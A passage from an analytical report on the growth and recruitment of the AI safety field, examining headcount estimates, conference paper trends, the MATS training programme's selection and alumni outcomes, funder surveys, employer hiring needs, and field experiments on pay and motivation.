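The influence of safety-minded people also depends on how many of them there are. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. At face value, the field grew by 40% a year, though part of the increase comes from a more thorough search in 2025.

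### Counting the field

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, drew on data from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the mentoring programme MATS, and then visited the organisations' websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and called the final figures intuitive guesses. More than half of the roughly 70 groups on his technical list had five people or fewer, so one person hired carelessly could make up a fifth of the staff.

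McAleese fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025. His chart gives Google DeepMind, for example, 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such research anywhere in 2015, but the chart shows about 50 for that year. Comparing McAleese's two technical estimates directly gives 26% a year. Kidd was still relying on McAleese's work in January 2026, when he put the field's growth at about 25% in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

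Most critics thought the totals were too small. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had really counted people at organisations known for AI safety, and had missed many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. McAleese had also put the centre at 10 technical FTEs, but the researcher thought 18 was closer. McAleese himself had suspected, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety research was growing faster in universities than in new organisations.

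Another reader noticed that the 2025 count had also raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for some time. The reader estimated that if this pattern continues, the true 2025 figure is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. A few errors inflated the count. McAleese listed one group twice, and he counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a staff member thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

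Safety staff are hardest to count at frontier companies. McAleese credited Anthropic with 40 technical safety FTEs, which surprised some readers. In November 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects in a single decision (section 4). That is a sixth of the technical field as McAleese counted it. Anthropic had presumably hired most of these people to improve its models, so a company can enlarge the safety field quickly without recruiting anyone for their commitment to safety.

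### Conference papers

The number of published safety papers has grown much faster than head counts. A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It identified 2,328 of them as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
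| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimate of technical FTEs doubled. People outside the established safety organisations wrote many of the new papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026, only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers that the project could read in full had such a link. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to explain the drop.

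This matters for Bostrom's proposal, which assumes that a field's first members can influence who joins. By 2026, the early safety researchers had little say over most of the people publishing safety papers at these conferences. The newcomers may care about safety just as much, since affiliations don't show how much someone cares, but no safety group selected them for it.

The classifier is seriously limited because it used only titles and abstracts, and because the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as false statements by models, is unclear. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, since researchers can describe an old kind of project as safety work once the subject becomes popular. The project did not assess whether a paper bears on catastrophic risk.

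Conferences also miss much of the field's work, which appears in reports, preprints and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Redwood Research, the nonprofit from section 2, specialises in this. The people behind the project concluded that the field should now concentrate on improving the quality and relevance of research by those already interested, rather than only on adding researchers and papers.

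### Whether safety is keeping up with capabilities

One of McAleese's readers guessed that the number of people working on AI capabilities grows by 30% to 40% a year. The reader noted that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubles roughly every two years. These facts support only a rough guess. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, and OpenAI's staff grew by 78% a year, but many OpenAI employees work in sales, law or other jobs that don't advance its models.

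If capability staff grow at a yearly rate c and safety staff at a rate s, the ratio of safety to capability staff halves every

ln 2 / ln((1 + c) / (1 + s)) years

If the number of capability researchers grows 35% a year and the number of safety researchers grows 21%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers halves in 6.3 years. Over that time, the number of safety researchers more than triples, while the number of capability researchers grows nearly sevenfold. A field that starts with one safety researcher for every ten capability researchers ends up with one for every twenty. With Kidd's figure of 25% for safety, the halving takes nine years.

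To grow at 35% instead of 21%, a technical safety field of 600 would need 210 new people in the first year instead of 126. The extra 84 are fewer than MATS admits in a single cohort, so a few training programmes could close the gap, provided employers have jobs for their graduates.

By contrast, safety's share of conference papers has risen every year since 2021. Both trends could be real if university researchers are turning to safety while companies hire faster for capabilities work. The staff ratio is also becoming less informative as AI systems take over more research, because the effort that goes into safety increasingly depends on how companies divide their computing power.

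### How MATS chooses people

MATS is the best-documented programme that trains safety researchers. It began with a small pilot in late 2021 and had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. Participants do research under a mentor for about three months, and roughly three-quarters of them continue for another six months or more. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. According to MATS (2026), a working analysis of the programme's own records, about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort received offers.

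The MATS programme displaces some research because mentoring takes researchers' time. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors about this for their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, and 95% said that taking on one more participant would have slowed their own projects. Participants make up for some of the lost time by helping with their mentors' research, and mentors often named progress on their own projects as a benefit. Because mentors' time was scarce, MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

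#### Pay

MATS wants people who are motivated to reduce catastrophic risk, and it uses low pay to deter those who only want a route into industry (see section 4). A separate organisation pays participants a grant, which fell from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, the following winter. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior engineer on a frontier company's safety team might earn around $350,000 a year, about six times the winter rate.

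The 2023 pay cut had more to do with the budget than with motivation. Past participants had said they would have joined for an average of $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. The lower rate let MATS accept about 18 more people. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't survey anyone who had stayed away because of the pay, and they had heard of one such person.

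The low pay is a weak test of commitment. Someone who wants the $350,000 job may accept a few months on a modest grant to get it. Kidd also says that safety staff at frontier companies earn as much as their colleagues in capability research, so they give up no pay by choosing safety. A graduate who turns down such a company for a nonprofit that pays half as much has shown more commitment than MATS could have detected at admission.

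#### Questions about risk

In 2026 MATS tested this more directly by asking applicants to rank AI risks and scoring from 0 to 100 how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants, but only 3.8% of the bottom fifth. The number of safety activities applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing, and their years of involvement predicted little.

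MATS introduced the score to learn whether people are working on safety for the right reasons, and regards it as an effective screen that uses few resources. But the score measures agreement with MATS. A careerist could probably learn the expected order in an afternoon, and a truth-seeking applicant with a good argument for a different order would lose points. It is also unknown whether high scorers do better research, since the 2026 cohort had no evaluations when MATS did the analysis.

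For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything known about applicants explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. For the second and third cohorts, this information included a reviewer's rating of each applicant's safety motivation. Each sample had fewer than 70 people, and no single feature strongly predicted ratings in all three.

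A programming test did no better, predicting who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Programming skill may still matter, because most of the people who would have failed for lack of it never got in. The same problem affects motivation, because if MATS has mostly kept careerists out, it can't know how they would have performed.

Mentors' ratings are also a poor measure of commitment as a separate quality. Mentors rate people on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation. A mentor who likes someone's research tends to think well of their motives too. So we can't tell, even from this unusually detailed set of records, whether committed people do better safety work than equally skilled people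 who care less.

### Jobs and standards

Critics have said that programmes like MATS train more researchers than the field can employ, supply people to capability research, and lower the quality of the field's thinking. In 2023 MATS responded to the first criticism by pointing to alumni who had founded organisations that hire others. It also counted people who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more safety work there or gain skills for a later safety job.

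The number of trainees has grown relative to the number of jobs since then. Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, much faster than the field. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train around 2,000 safety research fellows in 2026. A technical field of 600 that grows by 25% a year adds 150 jobs in a year. If the field is twice as large as McAleese thought, it adds 300. Some fellows attend more than one programme and others are still students, but most of the 2,000 can't expect a technical safety job soon.

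Kidd's explanation is that employers have money and vacancies but can't find enough people who meet their standards. New employees have to be good enough to justify the time spent managing them, and ideally able to manage others soon. If he is right, training more people to the same level will mainly produce more applicants who don't get hired. Selective programmes then look better than they did in section 3, because the model there treated every recruit as able to find useful work.

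MATS encourages participants to learn their mentors' views without just adopting them. It has required each participant to write a plan explaining which danger their research addresses, and has housed people from different research groups together to encourage debate. Several participants have changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'.

Mentors' ratings show no decline in quality. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average scores between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. But the critics worried about people who defer too much, and mentors are badly placed to notice when participants defer to them. Mentors may also judge each cohort by what they have come to expect.

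A programme of this size can narrow a field even if everyone in it is excellent. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had about 60 participants, when it estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers. Interpretability featured in 52% of the participants' final presentations. MATS recognised that its choice of mentors could steer the whole field, and planned to reduce interpretability's share.

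### Where the alumni went

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a survey from early to mid 2024, answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes (46%). Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports similar results from a small follow-up of people who had stayed on for the extension. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety work.

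Kidd's figures from January 2026 cover all 446 fellows. He said 80% had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though he included independent researchers who live on grants, and 98% were employed in some way. In 2026 MATS also reported the ratio used in section 4, eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capability job.

#### From 1.4% to one in nine

Much of the large gap between the survey and the later ratio comes from what each counts. The 1.4% is one person out of 72. MATS had first published 7%, which included two people who had finished the programme too recently and two who had replied late. Adding back only the late replies gives three out of 74, or 4.1%.

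The later ratio compares safety jobs with capability jobs, so the survey's independent researchers have to be excluded. That leaves about 35 people in safety jobs and one in a capability job. With the two late replies, the ratio is roughly 12 to 1, which is not far from 8 to 1. Two people change the result this much because the survey was so small.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered the survey. If 80% of alumni work on safety and the ratio is 8 to 1, about 10% work on capabilities. A random sample of 72 alumni would then have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including one or none of them. So either people in capability jobs were less likely to reply, which would be natural, or more alumni moved into such jobs after the survey. MATS said at the time that the survey was incomplete and that it was separately researching where every alumnus worked. The 8-to-1 ratio comes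 from long-term career data, so it deserves more weight than the 1.4%.

Both figures count safety jobs at frontier companies as safety work. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* worried that the programme's mentors, culture and selection produced people who disproportionately wanted to join such companies. Anyone who agrees with the critics in section 6 that these jobs do harm would want them counted separately. But Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and gave human feedback as his example.

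### Other programmes

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, works on a much larger scale. It has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. But McAleese counted only 1,100 FTEs in the entire field in 2025. It is far more likely that the field is much bigger than he thought, or that BlueDot counts jobs he left out, than that BlueDot has taught almost everyone in AI safety.

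80,000 Hours suggests that even if the courses made each of these people only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the total would be about 20. That would still be a good result for a team of seven if those 20 people were as capable as the staff who recruited them.

Adding different programmes' totals together would count many people more than once, because many attend several. Kidd advises applicants to take a BlueDot course before applying to MATS, and lists half a dozen other research programmes that could strengthen an application. Someone who attends three of them and gets a job can appear as a success in all three programmes' figures.

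Most of these programmes also train researchers. Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows in other work. If explaining AI to governments and the public now does more good than another research paper, as some of the commenters in section 3 believe, the field is training too large a share of its people for research.

### What the alumni would have done anyway

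A programme deserves credit only for the difference it makes. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked participants what they would most likely be doing without it. About 24% expected to do alignment research alone, 13% to do it with a mentor, and another 21% to work at a technology company on something else.

If the 37% who would have done alignment research without MATS would all have stayed in the field, and nobody else would have joined it, then MATS raised the share who work on safety from 37% to about 80%, or roughly 190 extra careers across 446 fellows. Neither assumption is safe, because independent researchers often give up when their money runs out, and someone with a technology job this winter may join a different safety programme next year.

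Kidd has argued that the fair comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope to find a mentor there. He says many of the people MATS rejects are very good and can't find a better option. That is evidence that a place at MATS is valuable, but it also means that if almost any participant had declined their place, someone nearly as good would have taken it.

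In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 named better skills as a benefit, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful people were more likely to answer. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another for the same job, in which case the field gains just the difference in quality between them.

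MATS could test its effect much better with data it already has. Mentors rank applicants, and in 2026 about 63 people ended up on a waiting list just below those who received offers. People just above and just below the dividing line must be similar, so if MATS followed both groups for several years, the difference between them would be a reasonable estimate of what the programme adds.

#### Quality

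Averages also don't show how much the best people matter. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* considers it plausible that the top one to five participants in a cohort account for most of its impact. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Apollo had 19 FTEs on McAleese's list, so it alone could outweigh the direct work of a dozen typical alumni. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme thought that 77% of the participants they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16% could found a new safety organisation.

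Publication counts are a poor measure of research quality. In the 2024 survey, 68% of MATS alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Of those who had published, 78% said this "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Neither figure measures whether anyone used the results.

#### Staying committed

Career records mostly show where people are a few months or years after a programme, but the case for choosing committed people depends on where they are much later. At the departure rates in section 3's model, 97% of people recruited selectively and 90% of those recruited openly are still at work after one year, and a survey of 72 people could easily miss that difference. After five years, the shares are 86% and 59%.

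Commitment can also change after people join. One alumnus told MATS that they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety without the community they found there. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and was starting to doubt that their work would make a difference. A test at admission could not have predicted either outcome, since both depended on what the field offered them afterwards. The alumni in the 2024 survey finished the programme between early 2022 and late 2023, so MATS can't compare all of them at the five-year mark until late 2028.

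## Surveys and interviews

MATS knows where its alumni work, but not how they came to care about AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many similar programmes, has asked people about this in two surveys. In 2023, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four things that had most influenced their careers. They wrote their own answers, which included partners and "inherent curiosity". Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% of them named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

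Yudkowsky's writing came next, with 11%, and 4% named Bostrom's. Yudkowsky's best-known essays were more than ten years old by then, so a founder's ideas can still affect who joins a field long after it began. Only 2% named MATS, which had barely started in the period the survey mostly covers, 2020 to 2022. Bergal warns against treating the figures as a guide to what works now.

The 2020 survey was similar but covered fewer people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited 242 people whom it or its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. It paid them $200 each, and 217 completed a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Respondents named 867 top influences. Open Philanthropy judged that 45–50% of these had to do with effective altruism and related communities. The rest included things like a naturally open mind or a supportive family.

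Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey answers suggested a fairly flat distribution of impact across field-building efforts, compared with what had seemed plausible beforehand. Before the survey, it had seemed plausible that a few efforts had over a hundred times more impact than the others. University groups were an exception, since those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact of all local and university groups. These groups may be unusually good, or their members may be better known to the advisers who chose the respondents. Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top universities, a narrow pool for a field whose members worry about thinking alike.

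### Who asks and who answers

Bergal admits that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. Respondents also knew that a funder was asking about its own grantees. Results from the 2020 survey suggest how much this can matter. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name them unaided. Rose suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

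In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61% considered it the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. A year later, only 20% of Coefficient Giving's respondents put it among their top four influences. The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so the gap isn't all due to who ran them. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone in the movement, also supports the broad pattern that 80,000 Hours is influential. The most common answers were personal contact, 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups.

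Missing respondents are a bigger problem than biased ones. Rose describes the 2020 results as mostly success stories, with very little about people who started towards this work and turned away. Suppose a university group persuades 50 students to work on AI safety and puts off 60 others who would otherwise have done so. A later survey of the field would include the 50 who credit the group and none of the 60 it put off, although the field would have ten more people if the group had never existed. Even those who stayed showed some sign of being put off. They were more often negative about organisations and writing from the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, than about the other influences on the list.

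An influence can also be important without being decisive. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that the people she met at Oxford perhaps led her to take AI safety seriously six months sooner. In section 3's model, an open recruit produces about 2.75 researcher-years over five years, while someone who would have joined six months later anyway adds only about 0.4, a seventh as much. The people Brewer met may have added more than that, because they also led her to a fellowship. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, thinks that without Harvard's AI safety group he would just have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Brewer and Kaufman would count equally in the 60%.

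The value that the 2020 survey assigned to each influence also depended on the funder's idea of a good career. Advisers weighted each respondent by how much good they expected that person to do. OpenAI ranked among the stronger positive influences because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Open Philanthropy notes that the survey took place before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Someone who thinks those jobs at OpenAI did harm could take the same answers as evidence against field-building.

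### The people employers want

Employers see a different part of the problem, namely which recruits they can use. For MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in early 2024 and sorted technical safety staff into three types:

- Connectors have original ideas about how AI could go wrong and what research would help.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results.
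- Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects.

Most organisations wanted Iterators, though those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more. Hardly any wanted Connectors without a strong record, and one interviewee complained of "idea guys" with weak ideas. Funders also preferred proposals within a few established research directions to speculative new ones.

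Several growing organisations had found that people with research vision were often bad at compromise. They therefore looked for people with good social skills and some knowledge of AI safety, and avoided those with strong opinions on strategy who might not cooperate with the current leadership. These preferences are sensible for a team with a deadline, but awkward for anyone who hopes the field will hire for truth-seeking, because a person who insists that the whole project should change direction, as in Bostrom's prototype example, is likely to have strong opinions on strategy.

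A reader of the report by yams and colleagues objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small laboratories already have a founder with a plan and want people to carry it out. If those plans are wrong, the field needs new founders, but existing employers have no reason to ask for them.

By late 2025, employers' expectations had started to change. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Interviewees thought AI was raising the standard for new staff, because juniors often accept bad AI-written code that senior engineers notice. "Research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance,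 seemed the most essential quality and the hardest to find.

Research taste overlaps with truth-seeking, since both involve recognising when a line of work has failed. But a researcher can have excellent taste in experiments and still never ask whether the company should be building the system.

#### Commitment or skill

Employers seem to treat technical skill as a requirement and commitment as something that can make up for inexperience in the field, though none of these interviews ranked the two. Nearly every safety job at a frontier company requires very strong programming. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people who can lead work independently and who also care deeply about AI risk, partly because small nonprofits can't match technology companies' pay. Ideally, candidates have already made career choices that reflect this concern.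 BlueDot also recommends its own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, but 30 hours is little time to give up for someone who wants a job.

In a small set of interviews in 2026 about operations jobs at AI safety organisations, employers disagreed about how much to weigh commitment when hiring. Some put it first, because a new employee can learn about the field later. Others looked mainly at professional competence, because they thought anyone who applied at these salaries had already shown commitment. The interviewers also suspected that hiring managers sometimes mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of concern about it. An applicant who knows the field's vocabulary may care less than a committed outsider who doesn't.

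MATS found that employers' strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was having worked with them, or a recommendation from a colleague who had. Some employers thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If employers can't judge independence from three months of daily work, they are unlikely to learn from an interview whether somebody would abandon a favourite project for safety's sake.

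### Whether the field needs more researchers

In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the scarcest people in AI safety are those who can run programmes, manage staff and start organisations. They drew on about 30 conversations with senior leaders. Many organisations told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who are competent, committed and familiar with the field.

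Topaz and colleagues were announcing a new residency for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) supports their claim. The 38 leaders who answered had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The shortage isn't universal, though. In the interviews about operations jobs, the leader of a small, established research group said that hiring for these jobs was not among its main problems, because it had filled its last vacancy through a personal recommendation.

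Scarcity doesn't make generalists more valuable than researchers, and Topaz and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that it does. Employers might also find more applicants suitable if they required less knowledge of AI safety. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in the field, who learned enough within weeks and made a large difference.

The shortage changes Bostrom's trade, because recruiting a manager from a charity or a government office needn't reduce technical work and may well increase it. One of the people behind the 2024 MATS interviews estimated that a manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators. Some organisations have had to turn researchers into managers because they had nobody else, and hiring managers from outside would let those people return to research. The trade is much less attractive if the new generalists come from research teams,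 as Bergal recommends for some of those teams' staff.

### Mistakes that people in the field see

The most detailed criticism of the field's culture comes from its own members. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean of the research nonprofit FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight thought it was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think independently enough.

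These complaints may well be connected. If people join a field because certain essays convinced them, the field will be full of people who agree with those essays, whether or not the arguments are sound. Ole Jorgensen, one of the interviewees, thought many people defer to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Asking such people whether they think for themselves wouldn't reveal this, since they would honestly say yes.

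Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, defended the early reliance on theory. Until a few years before the interviews, he said, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. If he is right, early field-builders gave up little useful experimental work, which supports Bostrom's advice for 2014. It also means that following the same advice today would require giving up more of this work, because such experiments are now possible.

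The complaints about insularity varied. Two people thought the community had dismissed researchers in AI ethics, who often work on the same technical problems. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two said that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people in the field complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field had become less fun. A rule of admitting only truth-seekers would give such people a respectable reason to keep others out.

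Richard Ngo, another interviewee, worried about how selection looks to outsiders. He thought the movement tried too hard to gain power, for example by favouring people concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants, and by recruiting high-school students. He accepted that some of this could be justified. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a group is selecting for commitment or rewarding its friends, and he said this had made many of them deeply distrust the movement. Selective recruiting may therefore make it harder to persuade the governments and companies that the recruits are supposed to influence.

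Five of the 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared them to oil companies founded by people worried about climate change. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention. These counts are minimums, since McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but the sample included nobody from there. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

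### How many AI researchers are worried

A group can turn people away only if enough suitable people remain. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give the most recent large-scale evidence on this. They listed 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020 and emailed a survey to a random 99,516 of them in mid-2024. Of the 4,260 respondents whose answers they analysed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. When asked for their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

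If the respondents were typical of the whole list, about 5,000 researchers would be most worried about existential risk and 6,600 about alignment and control, for a total of nearly 12,000 if nobody named both. Some of them already work on safety, but if one in twenty moved into it, that would almost double the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted. The estimate is rough because fewer than one in twelve of those invited responded, and because the list includes people from other fields who only use AI as a tool.

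The question also asked for a single worry, so it missed people who take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers asked for probabilities instead. Chalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) reports that respondents gave a median chance of about 5% to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an AI Impacts finding that roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Forty percent of O'Donovan and colleagues' list would be about 66,000 people.

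O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, said the survey encouraged baseless speculation because it never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned. Open-ended questions are probably more useful to recruiters, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance on a questionnaire but never otherwise thinks about it is unlikely to join.

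Being worried about AI is also very different from committing to work on safety. More people signed the frontier-company petition described in section 4 than McAleese counted in the whole field, but signing required little of them. It also isn't clear how many more researchers could be persuaded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, in which case teaching it would persuade more of them, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. A survey at one point in time can't show which explanation is right, and safety researchers who assume the first will be tempted to treat all disagreement as ignorance.

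### What the recruiting cost

Coefficient Giving's surveys are good evidence that field-building changes careers. They don't show that the change was worth the technical work given up for it, because nobody asked the recruiters what else they would have done. The recruits couldn't have answered for them, since a student who joined after a retreat doesn't know what research its organiser would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also didn't adjust its list of top influences for size or cost, so a programme that took years of senior researchers' time could rank above one that volunteers ran at weekends.

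The closest available evidence is the opinion of people who run the field. In February 2026, attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk chose up to three areas that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas and then given them each other's memos to read. Even if the attendees are right, their answer doesn't settle whether to give up technical progress to gain new researchers, because it lowers the value of both.

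## Field experiments on hiring for motivation or for skill

A randomised trial can show whether recruiting for commitment makes a field attract less talent. If chance decides which advertisement people see, a clear difference between the resulting groups of applicants almost certainly comes from the advertisement. Surveys of people already in the field can't show this, because they leave out everyone who would have answered a different advertisement. There appears to be no published randomised trial on recruiting safety-committed AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from public services in poorer countries, where officials worry that good pay and career prospects will attract people who care less about the work.

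These trials measure prosocial motivation, meaning how much someone cares about benefiting other people. This is closer to commitment to safety than to truth-seeking.

### Who applies

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to find gaps in public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi used this recruitment drive to test the effect of pay in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2012). According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, 65 recruitment sites advertised salaries of 5,000 pesos a month and 41 advertised 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on intelligence, personality and motivation.

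Applicants at the better-paid sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, or about three IQ points, and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, so higher pay attracted abler people with no apparent loss of motivation. But the motivation score came from a questionnaire that asked applicants to agree or disagree with statements about things like compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice (Finan, Olken and Pande 2015, *The Personnel Economics of the State*). Someone who wants the job has an obvious reason to agree, and cleverer applicants may be better at guessing which answers the employer wants.

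In Uganda, higher pay had the opposite effect on motivation. For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting part-time health promoters. These women visit households, give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and earn money by selling products such as soap and painkillers. Because earnings vary widely, leaflets could advertise very different figures for the same job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the figures were at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), up to 30,000 ($9) or up to 200,000 ($59).

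The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, and the lowest attracted two. But women who had volunteered in health care became less likely to apply, while those who never had became more likely. Finan and colleagues report early results in which applicants who had seen the medium or high figure were also 24 percentage points less likely to give money to a health charity. They were no better educated or richer than the others, so BRAC drew less motivated applicants without gaining ability, at least on those measures.

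A separate group of 6,845 women read the leaflets and answered questions without being able to apply. In the comparison group, 40% thought the job put earning money ahead of social goals such as improving community health, and advertising the highest pay raised this share by about 7 percentage points. Deserranno concludes that people expect a better-paid job to do less for the community. This expectation probably mattered more in Uganda than in Mexico, because the Ugandan women knew little about the job and it did combine health care with selling, while the Mexican job was government work at either wage.

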